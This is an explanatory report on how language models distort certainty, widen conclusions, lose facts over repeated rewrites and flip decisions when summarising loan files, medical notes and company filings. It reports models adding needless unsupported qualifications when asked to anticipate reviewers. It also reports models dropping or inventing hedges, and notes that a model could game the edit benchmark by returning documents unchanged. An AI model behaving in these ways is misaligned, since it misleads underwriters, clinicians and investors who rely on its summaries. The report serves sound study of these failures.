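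The two studies count different things. Many sentences in an X-ray report are plain observations without a hedge. Belem and colleagues include these in the total, so the rate per sentence can be low even when a model drops many of the hedges. For example, if one sentence in six contains a hedge and a model drops two in five of those hedges, about 7% of all sentences change.

The rates Du and colleagues report may also be too high. They used a rule-based program to find the marked statements, and reviewers judged the program correct on 82% of a sample. More than a third of the statements were firm denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so the results cover more than hedges.

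Clinicians' edits offer indirect evidence that model-written drafts can sound too certain. When clinicians replaced passages in AI-drafted notes, they removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381, according to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026). Some of the added hedges may qualify information that clinicians also added, so the difference does not measure how many hedges the drafts had lost.

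### Repeated paraphrasing and larger models

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase a sentence five times, each time starting from its previous version, and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first version, but X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share of sentences that became less certain stayed almost flat for all the models.

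Repeated rewriting can turn a possibility into a stated fact. In one example, "could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" in a later version and "are present" in a still later one. Each change looks small, so a reviewer who compared each version only with the one before it could miss the overall change.

Using a larger model did not reliably reduce distortion. Within the Claude family, distortion fell from 74.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Opus 4.7 in news rewriting, but only from 29.1% to 27.4% in X-ray paraphrases. GPT-5.4 mini distorted less than GPT-5.4 on both tasks. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, so its scores might have been biased towards its own writing, but an older type of scoring program ranked the GPT models in the same order.

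### Instructions to preserve certainty

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to keep the original certainty. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts for scientific findings: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". Together, these instructions reduced average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

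For paraphrases, most of the improvement came from fewer increases:

| Paraphrases of scientific findings | Original prompt | With all three instructions |
|---|---|---|
| More certain than the source | 26.7% | 19.4% |
| Less certain than the source | 23.9% | 20.7% |
| Total distorted | 50.6% | 40.1% |

With the instructions, increases and decreases in certainty were almost equal, so the models no longer made statements more certain on average. But two in five paraphrases were still distorted. If one loan summary presents unverified income as established and another casts doubt on income that the officer had verified, both summaries are wrong even though the average certainty is unchanged.

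Du and colleagues got similar results when they prompted models to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The share of retained statements with the right level of certainty rose from 43–46% to 56–63% in summaries for clinicians, but only from 34–39% to 43–48% in versions for patients, where plain language seems to make hedges harder to keep.

### Summaries that widen scientific conclusions

A rewrite can also strengthen a statement without removing an obvious hedge, by making it cover more cases. For example, changing "The shop met every repayment in 2025" to "The shop meets its repayments" turns a statement about one year into one that suggests a lasting habit.

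In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this kind of change in ten models' 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. Human coders marked a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without giving a quantity, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Peters and Chin-Yee then checked whether the summaries contained such conclusions more often than the originals.

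A trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and omitted the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

Overall, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The 100 medical abstracts allow the clearest comparison between models. Of these abstracts, 20% contained a generalised conclusion, and the table gives the percentage of summaries that did.

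| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they did not test this. The instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" also does not mention scope or tense, so a model could follow it and still widen a conclusion.

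The paper concludes that newer models tended to do worse. The table supports this for Claude and Llama, but with the simple request, ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The paper also reports no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the original abstracts, which is hard to accept for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it widened 22 of the 100 conclusions and narrowed only two.

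*AI Overgeneralizes Science*, by Grawitch, objects that Peters and Chin-Yee's study measures agreement with a text's wording, not exaggeration. Grawitch argues that readers expect a summary to interpret, and that scientists themselves go further than their abstracts when they discuss their results. He also tried the prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the effect did not reliably appear, though he calls this test anecdotal.

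A summary can be useful without widening the source's conclusions, although readers of popular science may want a broad statement. Experts had summarised the same 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. An underwriter needs a summary of a loan file to match the officer's wording, because the officer chose that wording to show what the evidence covered.

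### Possible causes

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already accept and weaken those they doubt. They compared the models' stated views on the scientific claims with the changes in the rewrites. The correlation was about −0.1, so prior belief does not explain the pattern. Zahraei and colleagues showed that models do alter claims that contradict what they have firmly learned, but few new research findings are likely to contradict such knowledge.

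Writing conventions are a more plausible cause. Science journalists often drop hedges, and a model trained on a lot of journalism may do the same when asked for news. Claude and Gemini often used phrases such as "Researchers have discovered" in their news versions. This explanation fits the higher rates of distortion in news versions, but it can't account for the distortion in ordinary paraphrases.

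Shortening also contributes, since hedges are easy to cut. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But several models still raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

Training on human preferences may also reward confident answers. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may prefer answers that sound helpful and widely applicable. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues found that a preference for confident wording emerged after this kind of training, and that the programs that scored answers penalised uncertainty. That research covered answers to questions, so it is only indirect evidence about rewriting.

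Models may also treat broad statements as better supported. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to rate 18 scientific conclusions in different wordings. Laypeople considered unqualified statements, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. This could explain why models use such wording, although a model's ratings do not always predict what it writes.

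Failure to recognise hedges is probably a smaller factor. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how certain a statement was, it chose the correct level from a five-level scale 78% of the time. When summarising without a specific instruction, it preserved the level of certainty in fewer than half of the statements it kept.

The evidence conflicts on whether making a model's output less random helps preserve a statement's level of certainty. Setting the temperature to zero increased certainty distortion in tests by Belem and colleagues, but it reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% in tests by Peters and Chin-Yee. The two studies used different measures and mostly different models, so a bank can't assume that a low temperature will preserve the hedges in its records.

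### Why a risk analysis can sound more tentative

ChatGPT's rewrites of Chinese loan assessments contained many more tentative words than the originals, which may seem odd if models tend to remove hedges. This is probably because ChatGPT was asked for factors against repayment, which required predictions.

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that the instructions matter. They gave models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and changed only the instructions. They then counted qualifications in the output that the original paragraph did not support, such as a statement that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion.

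When asked only to polish the text, no model added more of these qualifications than the authors had used. The number rose when models were asked to make the paragraph hold up under peer review, and was highest when they were asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning reviewers, also had a large effect.

GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, added the most unsupported qualifications. When it revised results paragraphs for peer review, it produced 1.30 per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals and 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5. It also rejected 7.9% of the authors' claims. Two doctoral students checked its changes against the full papers and found that most of the rejections corrected overstated claims, but that most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information.

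A request to look for weaknesses can therefore produce useful criticism along with needless caution. It does not ensure that the original hedges survive. In this invented example, both versions contain two hedges:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Officer's assessment | "The applicant has unverified side income of about $8,000." |
| Risk analysis | "The applicant has side income of $8,000, which may fall and might not cover an emergency." |

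The analysis has dropped both of the officer's hedges and is tentative only about the future. A program that counts tentative words would miss this, because the total is the same. To detect it, a checker has to compare the certainty of each statement with that of the matching statement in the source record.

### From medical notes to loan files

Belem and colleagues suggest that certainty changed less in X-ray sentences because these describe one patient, whereas scientific findings resemble general claims that are common in training data and that models may restate in familiar terms. They did not test financial records. By the same reasoning, though, an officer's remark about the prospects of the retail trade may be more likely to change in certainty than a note about one shop's takings, because it is a more general claim.

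This explanation is uncertain because the tests differed in other ways. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, which makes models more likely to replace hedges along with other wording. The prompt for X-ray sentences had no such instruction. The researchers had also chosen half of the X-ray sentences for sounding certain.

Loan assessments may contain few hedges. The Chinese loan officers' assessments had 0.5–0.7 tentative words per 100 words, compared with 4.84 hedges per 100 words in the X-ray sentences and 1.54 in the scientific findings. This comparison is rough because the languages and word lists differ. If a 200-word assessment contains one tentative word, a rewrite that drops it may remove the officer's only sign of doubt.

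## What happens when text is rewritten again and again

A loan assessment may go through several rewrites. One model puts the officer's text into the bank's standard format, another turns that version into a memo, and a third shortens the memo for the credit committee. A year later, a reviewer may ask for a summary of the memo instead of going back to the original file. Each model receives only the previous version, so it can't detect which facts earlier rewrites dropped or changed.

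Suppose the memo gives the applicant's income as $68,000 when the officer verified only $60,000. If the committee's summary copies the memo's figure, it will also be wrong, but someone who checks it against the memo will find no error.

### Why lost information does not return

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, explains why later rewrites cannot repair earlier ones. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), a paper on how AI systems store information, applies it to compressed text:

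I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

Here X is the original text, Z is a version made only from X, and A is the answer to a later question about the facts. I(A; X) measures how much information X contains about A. The inequality means that Z cannot contain more information about A than X does. The same limit applies to each later version made only from the one before it. If the memo omits that the side income is unverified, a model that has only the memo might guess this correctly, but nothing in the memo supports the guess.

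The inequality means that rewriting a text cannot recover lost information, but it need not lose more, since a perfect copy holds as much information as its original. The oldest facts have the most chances to be lost. *ConCise* (2026), a paper on systems that search for information over several rounds, points out that when a model keeps a running summary, it rewrites the early facts every time it adds new ones. In a loan file summarised this way, the officer's first assessment would be rewritten more times than last month's note.

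If each rewrite keeps a share r of the facts it receives, then after n rewrites:

Share of original facts left = rⁿ

If each rewrite keeps 90% of the facts, about 66% remain after four rewrites. This estimate may be too low for summaries of equal length, because Trienes and colleagues found that a model mostly selects the same facts each time. It is too high if each summary is much shorter than the last.

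### A test built on reversible edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how errors accumulate over long chains of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, pairs every editing instruction with its reverse. A model carries out the first instruction, then receives the result in a new session and undoes the edit. If it makes no mistakes, this restores the original document, so nobody has to write a correct answer for each edit.

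One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one round trip, the model splits the ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them into one file in date order. If it drops a payment while splitting or changes an amount while merging, the final ledger will differ from the original. Other edits convert the amounts to euros or put the ledger into a different accounting format. When an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of sections, the instructions require the model to record that information in a separate file.

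The benchmark has 310 of these work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, Python code, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Each contains real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), usually 5 to 10 pairs of instructions, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that are unnecessary for the edits. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models over ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and repeated edits in environments that had fewer than ten.

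Each field had its own scoring program. The recipe program extracts ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. General scoring methods were much less reliable. The best one used GPT-5.4 as a judge, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with those of the specialised programs when the two versions of a document were similar in length.

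A model could get a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify 12,409 editing steps. By its classification, the models attempted at least part of the edit in 93.8% of the steps and only part of it in 16.7%. These partial edits may have been easier to reverse, which would have raised the scores slightly.

### Scores after 2 and 20 interactions

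The last column of this table shows what the final score would have been if every round trip had caused the same proportional loss as the first. All figures are percentages.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
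| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | Below 0.1 |

The three best models lost an average of 25% over 20 interactions, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Short tests did not always predict the results of long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but finished 16 points apart.

Laban and colleagues required each scoring program to deduct at least a tenth of the score if a tenth of the document was missing, but it could deduct more. The losses therefore don't measure the share of facts that ended up wrong. They also don't measure how often an edit fails, although IT Brew's *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?* reported that the best models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time".

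Results varied by field. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it still scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. In Python, 17 of the 19 models met this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did worse on ordinary prose than on code, and earnings statements were among the harder documents.

In this test, the final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o (November 2024 version) to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026 version). The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in the table and would probably do better.

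### Why the loss slows down

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after its first round trip and 71.5% after its tenth. Its loss per round trip fell from 5.7% in the first to 0.8% in the tenth. If the loss had stayed at 5.7%, it would have kept about 56% (0.943¹⁰) after ten.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an analysis of memory in AI systems, predicts that errors in repeated summaries should grow faster than the number of summaries, because a stored mistake affects what the system looks up for the next one. Losses in DELEGATE-52 slow down instead, which may be because it has no such feedback from a search tool.

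Repeating the same edits explains part of the slowdown. In a separate test on 50 fields, GPT-5.4 kept about 87% of a document when it made the same round trip ten times, but 67% when the edits varied. Many of the later edits in the main test were repeats, so Laban and colleagues suspect that 20 entirely new interactions would do more damage.

Averaging may explain more of the slowdown. Suppose half of all documents lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% of what remains in every round trip. On average, 94.3% is left after one round trip, as for GPT-5.4, and 65% after ten. The average loss per round trip shrinks even though each document's rate of loss stays the same.

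The loss does not stop, however. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7%.

### Rare but large errors

The smooth averages hide sudden drops in individual documents' scores. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused at least 80% of the total loss for every model. After 20 interactions, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents had at least one critical failure, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for GPT-5.4.

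A small trial could easily miss critical failures. GPT-5.4 had one in 13.9% of its first round trips, so someone who checked five of these documents would have a 47% chance of seeing none (0.861⁵) and might conclude that the model was safe to use.

### Deletion and alteration

Laban and colleagues separated missing content from altered content in 38 fields where they could count items, such as the entries in a ledger:

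Coverage = items in the final document ÷ items in the original, up to a maximum of 1

Loss from deletion = 1 − coverage

Loss from alteration = coverage − score

For example, if 90 of 100 ledger entries remain and the score is 0.75, deletion accounts for 0.10 of the 0.25 lost and alteration for the other 0.15. Deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for two weak models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

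Applying these shares to the final scores gives a rough estimate that GPT-4o lost about 60 points through deletion and 25 through alteration, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 7 and 20. Most of the improvement therefore came from deleting less. Alteration made up a larger share of Claude Opus 4.6's loss, but this doesn't mean that stronger models alter more. The two models' rates of alteration are hard to compare because GPT-4o had less surviving content left to alter.

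Counting items also underestimates deletion, because an invented entry can offset a missing one. When the researchers labelled individual failures by type in a second analysis, deletion made up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o, a much smaller difference.

Alterations are harder to notice than deletions. A data scientist interviewed by IT Brew suggested checking the word count of any document that should stay the same. A word count would reveal a missing page, but not a debt changed from $1,900 to $1,090.

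### Document length, distracting files and tools

Longer documents suffered more, and the difference grew with each round trip. This table gives GPT-5.4's scores in the additional tests, as percentages:

| Test | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Document of 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Document of 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |
| Main test, with distracting files | 94.3 | 71.5 |
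| Main test, without distracting files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| Main test, with tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |

Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after 2 interactions and 3.6 after 20. The length test covered only five fields, so the exact figures are uncertain. Removing the distracting files barely helped at first but raised the score by 6.3 points by the end. A bank may therefore cause extra errors if it gives a model the whole loan file when the task requires only one document.

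All four models tested did worse, by an average of 6 points, when they had tools to read and write files and run Python code. They often rewrote whole files, although they could have written a program to change one line and leave the rest of the document alone. They also had no dedicated command for replacing a short passage. A better set of tools might reverse the result.

Microsoft Research accepted this limitation in a May 2026 follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It called DELEGATE-52 a stress test and said that commercial systems can reduce errors with specialised tools, verification and human oversight. The benchmark did not test those systems, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

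### Chains of translation and rephrasing

An earlier paper, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), tested much longer chains by having models translate ordinary English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. The texts were 150 book summaries, 150 film scripts and 150 BBC news articles, each 100 to 200 words long. The main models were two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

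One news article reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After the article had been translated into Thai and back ten times, it reported that a bus had received a $50,000 fine because of a falling rock. After 100 times, it reported that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. The number 50,000 remained throughout, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. A check for only the original numbers would have missed this.

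Mohamed and colleagues measured factual accuracy as the share of atomic facts in each version that the original supported, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This measures precision, so omitted facts don't lower the score. On news articles, Llama's accuracy fell about four and a half times as fast with Thai as with French. The researchers suggest that models handle Thai less well because their training data contained less of it.

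Accuracy fell quickly in more complicated chains. When two models took turns translating through French, Thai, Chinese and German, accuracy dropped to 5.4% after ten rounds and 4% after 100. Almost all the loss came in the first ten rounds, which contained 50 translations.

In the test closest to a bank's rewriting, models rephrased 30 news articles 100 times, without translation, and were told to preserve the full meaning. The articles drifted from their originals anyway, and accuracy was still falling at the end. Llama preserved the articles best, and a mixture of Llama, Mistral and Gemma did worst. A bank that uses different models for successive rewrites could face the same problem, but this test is too small and its models too old to show how serious it would be.

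### What limited the drift

Lower temperatures helped preserve accuracy in a test where Llama repeatedly translated 30 articles into French and back. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised, while at 1.0 it kept falling. Near zero, a model rewrites the same text the same way each time, so once an earlier version reappears, the chain repeats. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of chains that enter short cycles like this, and of others that keep changing when sampling is more random.

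A stable chain can still be wrong, because a model can repeat an early error as consistently as a correct figure. A chain can also be stable in one respect while still changing in another. In tests by Belem and colleagues, X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain as they were repeatedly paraphrased.

More specific instructions also helped. Llama preserved more when Mohamed and colleagues told it not to add, omit or modify any details than when they only asked for a translation. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of experiments with groups of AI agents, discusses an earlier experiment in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the meaning drifted faster. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), explicitly asking models to preserve the original code reduced unnecessary changes.

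### How closely reversible edits resemble loan summaries

Some work on loan files closely resembles the edits in DELEGATE-52, such as moving an assessment into a new template, converting currencies or sorting debts by lender. These changes should preserve every fact, and the benchmark gives good reason to check that they do, especially in long files.

A summary is different because it leaves facts out on purpose. A model can't rebuild a full loan assessment from a one-paragraph summary, so a round trip would penalise even an excellent summary. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a paper on memory in language models, argues that summaries discard specific numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first. These include facts a lender needs, such as an applicant's exact side income or a recommendation that depends on a guarantor. DELEGATE-52 may therefore underestimate what a chain of summaries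 would lose.

In other ways, the main test was probably harsher than a bank's use would be. Its documents were many times longer than the Chinese loan assessments, which averaged 209 words, and few assessments will go through 20 rewrites. The scores after two to six interactions are probably more relevant to a bank, and GPT-5.4 still scored 85.4% after six.

The scoring programs also compare structured content, so they may miss a dropped hedge or a change of tone. A loan assessment could score well on such a test even if "appears honest" had become "is honest".

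### Summaries of summaries

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested repeated summarising more directly, with six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol. The models played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In another, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. Each agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own round.

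The chain of agents learned less with every model. Between 19% and 48% of the improvement that a model gained from its full history did not survive the notes. Liu then changed what the agents could read:

| What the next player received | What the writer of the note could read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one round | 19–48% of the improvement lost |
| A 300-character note | The records of all rounds so far | 70–82% of that loss recovered, in the games where it was largest |
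| The records of all earlier rounds | No note needed | No loss |

Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one, rather than from the length of the notes. When GPT-6.1 Sol had access to the full record, its notes contained 47% of the rules, compared with 24% when it wrote each note from the previous one. Telling the agents to record evidence, revise the old note or keep a structured list made little difference.

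The games differ from loan files because the agents had to work out the rules for themselves, whereas a loan officer states most facts outright. The results are most relevant to patterns that emerge over time. Suppose a borrower makes one late payment in each of three years, and each annual summary leaves it out as minor. A reviewer who has only last year's summary and this year's payments will see one late payment instead of the three in the full file.

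## Whether a summary leads to the same decision as its source

A summary that leaves out context can change a decision even if every sentence in it is true. An investor who reads only that a company's revenue rose by 12% may expect the growth to continue, even though most of the increase came from one contract that has since ended.

A summary can also shift the balance of the evidence. Suppose a loan file contains six reasons to lend and six reasons not to, and the summary has room for only five of them. If the model keeps four reasons to lend and one reason not to, the application looks strong even though the evidence in the file was evenly balanced.

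A summary could cause a decision flip, meaning that it leads to a different decision than the source record does. To count flips, researchers need to compare the decision made from the summary with the one made from the source.

### A test on company reports

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on reports from the S&P 100, a group of 100 large US companies. They used 300 quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts, from the first three quarters of the 2025 financial year. From each filing they took only the section where managers explain the results.

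GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, summarised each document in exactly 20 bullet points. Its instructions were to choose the 20 most material facts and put one in each bullet. The summaries were about 4% as long as the originals.

Lee and colleagues then had two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, act as investors. Each estimated the probability of three outcomes for the company's shares in the next quarter: a loss of more than 5% (bearish), a gain of more than 5% (bullish), or anything in between (neutral). The researchers instructed the models to use only the text provided, not prior knowledge of the company. They ran each model on each text three times, averaged the probabilities, and took the most probable outcome as the decision.

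Lee and colleagues call the preservation of a decision "information fidelity", as distinct from faithfulness.

### Flip rate and total variation distance

The flip rate counts changed decisions:

Flip rate = documents whose decision changes ÷ all documents

It misses changes in confidence that leave the decision the same. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved between outcomes:

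Total variation distance = ½ × the sum of |probability from the source − probability from the summary| over the three outcomes

This is the formula that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues applied to summaries of customer calls. A distance of 0 means identical probabilities and 1 is the maximum. In this invented example, the probabilities appear in the order bearish, neutral, bullish:

| Document | From the source | From the summary | Distance | Flip? |
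|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.46, 0.44 | 0.10, 0.44, 0.46 | 0.02 | Yes, neutral to bullish |
| B | 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.55, 0.30 | 0.25 | No |
| C | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.05 | No |

The flip rate is one in three, and the average distance is 0.11. The decision for document A flips although the probabilities hardly change, because the source was already close to the boundary. Document B's summary makes the investor much less sure without changing the decision. The flip rate treats a move from neutral to bullish the same as a move from bearish to bullish, although the second could cost an investor far more.

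### Flips compared with rereading the same text

A model may give different answers when it reads the same text again, so some flips would occur without any summary. Lee and colleagues measured this by having the decision models reread the original documents:

| Measure | Source reread | 20-bullet summary |
|---|---|---|
| Filings: flip rate | 7.0% | 31.5% |
| Filings: average distance | 0.050 | 0.153 |
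| Calls: flip rate | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Calls: average distance | 0.041 | 0.128 |

Subtracting the baseline suggests that summarising changed roughly one decision in four for filings and one in five for calls. The spread that Lee and colleagues report implies baseline flip rates for filings of about 3% for one decision model and 11% for the other. Both are far below the flip rates for summaries, which were 33.0% with Gemini and 29.9% with Claude.

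The result held for all four summarisers that Lee and colleagues tried, each of which produced more than twice as many flips as rereading did. It also held when Gemini chose between five ranges of return instead of three possible decisions. The summaries then flipped 36.0% of its decisions on filings and 30.7% on calls.

Lee and colleagues varied the summary length from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 of the documents. Longer summaries reduced the average distance, especially between 20 and 40 bullets, but flips stayed well above the baseline. This makes sense if many sources are close to a boundary, as document A is, because even a small shift in probability can then change the decision.

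### Lost context

Lee and colleagues suspected that the summaries kept headline results and dropped the facts needed to interpret them. To test this, they had a model split each document into atomic facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts were the main signals for an investor, such as a rise in sales. Context facts included comparisons, causes and caveats. The rest was boilerplate, such as a general description of the business.

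Context facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries, or about two facts in a list of 20 instead of five. The loss was smaller for earnings calls, which were shorter, so more of their facts fitted into 20 bullets.

In a second test, Lee and colleagues checked whether the missing context caused the flips. They took summaries that had flipped a decision, added facts the summariser had left out, and ran the decision model on them again. For comparison, they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts from the same document.

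| Facts added to the summary | Filings: original decision restored | Calls: original decision restored |
|---|---|---|
| Context facts | 37% | 33% |
| Boilerplate or random facts | 16–19% | 19–27% |

Some of the recoveries in the bottom row are probably chance, since a decision that flipped because of random variation may flip back on the next reading. On filings, adding context facts restored about 20 percentage points more decisions than adding other facts did. Missing context therefore seems to explain a substantial minority of the flips, but most remained even after Lee and colleagues put it back.

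The comparison with boilerplate is partly circular. The sorting prompt defined a context fact as one whose absence would change how the decision model interprets a headline, and boilerplate as text that does not matter to the decision. If the sorting worked at all, context facts were bound to restore more decisions than boilerplate. The comparison with random facts is fairer. Lee and colleagues did not add back headline facts alone, so their test can't show whether missing context does more damage than missing results.

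### The Lockheed Martin call

One earnings call shows how a small difference in wording can change a decision. Managers at Lockheed Martin, a US arms manufacturer, described possible work on Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, as fluid and said they could not yet put a figure on it. They also warned that the losses already recorded on older programmes did not rule out further problems.

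In its summary of the transcript, GPT-5.4 mini wrote, "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside," and left out the warning about the older programmes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the warning and wrote that nobody could quantify Golden Dome until the government had settled its design and budget. Gemini reached a neutral decision from the full transcript and from DeepSeek's summary, but a bullish one from GPT-5.4 mini's.

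Both summarisers' prompts told them to keep caveats, but that instruction alone did not prevent the omission. The example also shows that an omission can make a certainty distortion harder to discount. "Main new upside" exaggerates the opportunity, and a reader could have allowed for that if the summary had added that the managers had no figure for it.

### Different summarisers, different decisions

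Lee and colleagues plotted how each of the four summarisers shifted decisions for each company. Some summarisers tended to make the decision model more bearish and others more bullish. The companies with the largest shifts also differed from one summariser to another.

On average, summaries of the same document by two different summarisers led to the same decision 75% of the time. Some of the disagreement was random, because the decision models made the same decision only about 90% of the time when given the same source again, and the rest came from the summaries.

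A summariser's random mistakes partly cancel out over many loans, but errors that consistently favour one side do not. If a bank's summariser tended to make applications look stronger, the bank would take on more risk without having decided to. Switching to another model could then change the bank's approval rate even if its lending policy stayed the same.

### Asking for context and auditing the result

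Lee and colleagues compared several ways of shortening the documents to about the same length:

| Method | Filings flipped | Calls flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request for the 20 most material facts | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Separate summaries of each part, joined together | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Automatic deletion of the least informative words (LLMLingua) | 49.8% | 59.7% |
| Two models' summaries, merged by a model | 25.6% | 21.7% |
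| Request to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Audit of two summaries that keep context | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Under the request to keep context, the summariser had to give each figure with the comparison that explains it, such as last year's result or the company's own forecast. It had to include caveats and opposing evidence only if they changed the interpretation. These summaries were no longer than those from the simple request, so the improvement came from what they included.

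The prompt also told the summariser that another model would make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgement from the bullets alone, and that the bullets should lead to the same judgement as the full source. Lee and colleagues did not test these instructions separately from the request for context, so either could have caused the improvement. A bank could similarly tell the summariser that an underwriter will decide on the loan from the summary. But a summariser has to assess the application itself before it can preserve the source's overall message, and if that assessment is wrong, it may select facts that support the wrong decision.

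For the audit, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each wrote a summary using the context prompt. An AI agent (a model that can use tools) then looked for claims and omissions that differed between the two. It searched the source for the relevant passages at least four times and recorded whether each summary overstated the evidence or missed something important. It chose the summary with the lower risk of overstatement and used coverage to break ties. In the Lockheed Martin case, it chose DeepSeek's summary.

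The agent had to choose one summary and leave it unchanged. When Lee and colleagues let it edit the text in early experiments, it tended to break the context the summaries had preserved. Guo and colleagues' system similarly introduced new errors while correcting claims about company filings.

### Which improvements were significant

The audit looks best on average, but some of the differences could be due to chance. The next table gives the change in the flip rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant.

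| Comparison | Decision model | Filings | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request → context request | Gemini | −11.7 (−17.7 to −5.3) | −1.7 (−7.4 to 4.0) |
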